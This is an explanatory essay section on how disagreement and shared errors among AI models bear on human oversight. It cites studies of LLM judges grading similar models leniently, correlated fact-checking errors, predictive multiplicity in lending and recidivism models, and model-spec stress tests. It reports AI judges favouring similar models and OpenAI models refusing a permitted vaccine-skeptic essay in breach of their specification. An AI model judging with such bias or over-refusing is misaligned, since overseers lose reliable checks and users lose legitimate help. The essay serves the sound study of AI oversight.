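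Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge without an answer key whether other models' written answers were right. They measured similarity with CAPA, an extension of error consistency. Ordinary error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match, but CAPA counts them as a disagreement. CAPA also uses the models' probabilities, so two models that prefer opposite options by 51% to 49% count as nearly the same.

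All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers accounted for the graded models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, answering 51% correctly compared with the small Qwen model's 41%. Excluding a model from grading itself does not solve this problem, because a similar model from another company may be just as lenient.

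Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike. If that trend has continued, a second model is becoming less useful as a check while people are finding it harder to spot errors. Both studies used models that are now old, but a more recent experiment found a similar pattern.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave four models the same evidence on 300 claims. Each model decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was not enough to decide. Error consistency was 0.78 between Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B, which come from different companies, but only 0.52 between Qwen 27B and the smaller Qwen 9B. Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

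The two larger models, Qwen 27B and Gemma, were more cautious than Qwen 9B and often answered that there wasn't enough evidence. One claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while both larger models declined to decide. The instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models arguably followed them more literally. Some of their shared errors may therefore come from interpreting the instructions the same way rather than from lacking the same knowledge.

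Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which some models proposed quotations as evidence and another model audited them. They expected an auditor from a different family to share fewer errors with the Qwen 27B judge, but replacing a Qwen auditor with Gemma did not reduce the shared errors. The procedure improved most on a single judge's verdicts when the procedure and the judge made the least similar errors. This comparison covers only six arrangements, but it suggests that an overseer should choose a second model by measuring $\kappa$ on cases with known answers rather than by its developer.

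### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Statistical models that predict people's behaviour can have the opposite problem, because two equally accurate models often disagree. For example, if two lending models are each wrong about 10 of 100 applicants, and never about the same person, they disagree about 20 applicants. Their accuracy doesn't show which model the bank should use. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and they call the conflicting predictions predictive multiplicity.

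*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured how common such conflicts are in eight datasets. It counted the people whose prediction could change if the developer chose another model with accuracy within 1% of the best. Their share ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. In COMPAS data on violent reoffending, it was 73% for African-Americans and 37% for white people, so the choice of model can affect one group far more than another.

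Counting only yes-or-no decisions can hide other conflicts between models. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models with nearly equal performance make the same decision about everyone, but one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. An official who sees the risk scores could form a very different impression of that person depending on which model is used.

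Those figures count a person as affected if any suitable model disagrees, so they show how many people could be affected, not how often two particular models will conflict. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that many similarly accurate models for predicting reoffending agreed far more than in the theoretical worst case. Where the models conflict, the paper recommends giving each inmate the lowest risk score any of them produces. This removes the arbitrariness by always giving the inmate the benefit of the doubt, but whether that is acceptable depends on the harm from underestimating a risk.

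Freiesleben and colleagues identified conflict between equally accurate models as one of the grounds on which a refused applicant could appeal. But other companies' models may reach the same decision. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each ranked real résumés with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so shared errors explain only part of the difference.

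In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 358 Americans what should happen when two equally good models disagree. Participants compared up to six options, two at a time. They chose a human expert in 80% of the comparisons that included one, and a random outcome in 28% of those that included it, although some philosophers consider a lottery the fairest solution. They also disliked ignoring the second model, which is what developers usually do. Learning that equally good models can disagree did not significantly change their overall view of whether the AI system was fair.

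Sending every conflict to an expert may be impractical. Meyer and colleagues cite estimates that multiplicity affects 44% or 69% of COMPAS predictions, depending on the type of model. They suggest combining several models to reduce the number of conflicts, then asking a person to decide the rest.

Experts may also be less affected by the choice of model than the conflicts between models suggest. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score.

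The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off. An overseer who had little other information might rely on the score much more. The officers saw only one score per applicant, so the experiment does not show what they would have done if they had known the models disagreed.

### Disagreements that reveal faults in the rules

Sometimes models disagree because their instructions are unclear. AI companies write specifications, documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to look for gaps in these documents.

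Researchers started from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which two of the values conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Doing exactly what the user asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

Another model scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each of the two values. The disagreement on a request $x$ among a set of models $M$ is the larger of the two standard deviations:

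$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{STD}\bigl(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\bigr)$$

Here $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement of 1.5 or more as high, which requires two models' scores to differ by at least 3 points. In over 70,000 of about 300,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially.

The researchers checked responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification to see whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules. Three models judged each response by majority vote. One judge, o3, was also among the five models tested. A response failed if the judges found that it broke the specification or that its compliance was unclear.

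| | Random requests | Requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five models passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The bottom row is the most informative. If five models respond in very different ways and every response fails, the specification may leave no acceptable response. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in requests for information that could be dangerous but could also serve legitimate research. Refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions, and helping broke the safety rules.

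Other disagreements revealed rules that were too vague. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response stressed social equity and another stressed market forces. Both failed the requirement to be objective, but the specification didn't define an objective answer. In another case, all the models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. Every response passed, so the specification gave no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

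Models from different companies follow different rules, so they may disagree because their developers wanted different behaviour. These five models came from one company and were trained on the same specification, so its wording is a more likely cause of their disagreement. The table also shows that disagreement is only a reason to investigate, since all five models failed on just one in 20 of the disputed requests.

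Agreement can hide faults here too. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. A search for disagreements would have missed this, but the judges considered it a violation because, under the specification, models should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

Agreement among the judges was only moderate, with each pair agreeing in 68% to 77% of cases. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The specification was unclear about whether an omission can break the rule on accuracy. The company could fix that by adding a sentence or an example, whereas retraining one model to copy another would leave the rule unclear.

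### What to show the overseer

The simplest display is a vote, such as "three of four models would refuse this loan". It is quick to read, but it can make the answers of similar models look independent. In the bacon case, a majority vote of Qwen 9B, Qwen 27B and Gemma would have given the wrong verdict. Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. When Pavlíček and colleagues asked Qwen 9B five times with the evidence in a different order, the majority verdict was right on 196 claims, compared with 186 for a single answer. The gain is useful, but the vote and the single answer still tended to be wrong on the same claims, with an error consistency of 0.83.

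The dissenting answer shows the overseer the alternative, and its reasons can show what the dispute is about. In the bacon case, Qwen 27B's stated reason was that no passage gave the men's names. A fact-checker who reads that can look up the names or decide that they don't matter. CMP could help similarly if the display marked the lowest-probability tokens, such as "1942".

Reasons can also make a bad answer look well supported. In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. One procedure then rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine but had nothing to do with animals. An overseer would probably notice this if shown the passage, but might not if shown only "refuted, with a source".

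None of these studies tested whether seeing a vote, a dissenting answer or the reasons behind it helps people make better decisions. Pavlíček and colleagues say that whether their procedure's record helps a human checker still needs to be studied. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment by Si and colleagues in which one model argued both sides of a claim. Seeing both arguments helped people when the model's usual verdict was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Showing a dissent in every case could have the same effect.

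Showing dissent only when models actually disagree might avoid some of that harm, because people would see fewer weak objections to correct answers. A fair test would include cases where the majority is wrong and cases where all the models make the same mistake. In the latter, there would be no dissent to show, so the overseer would have to find the error without help from the comparison.
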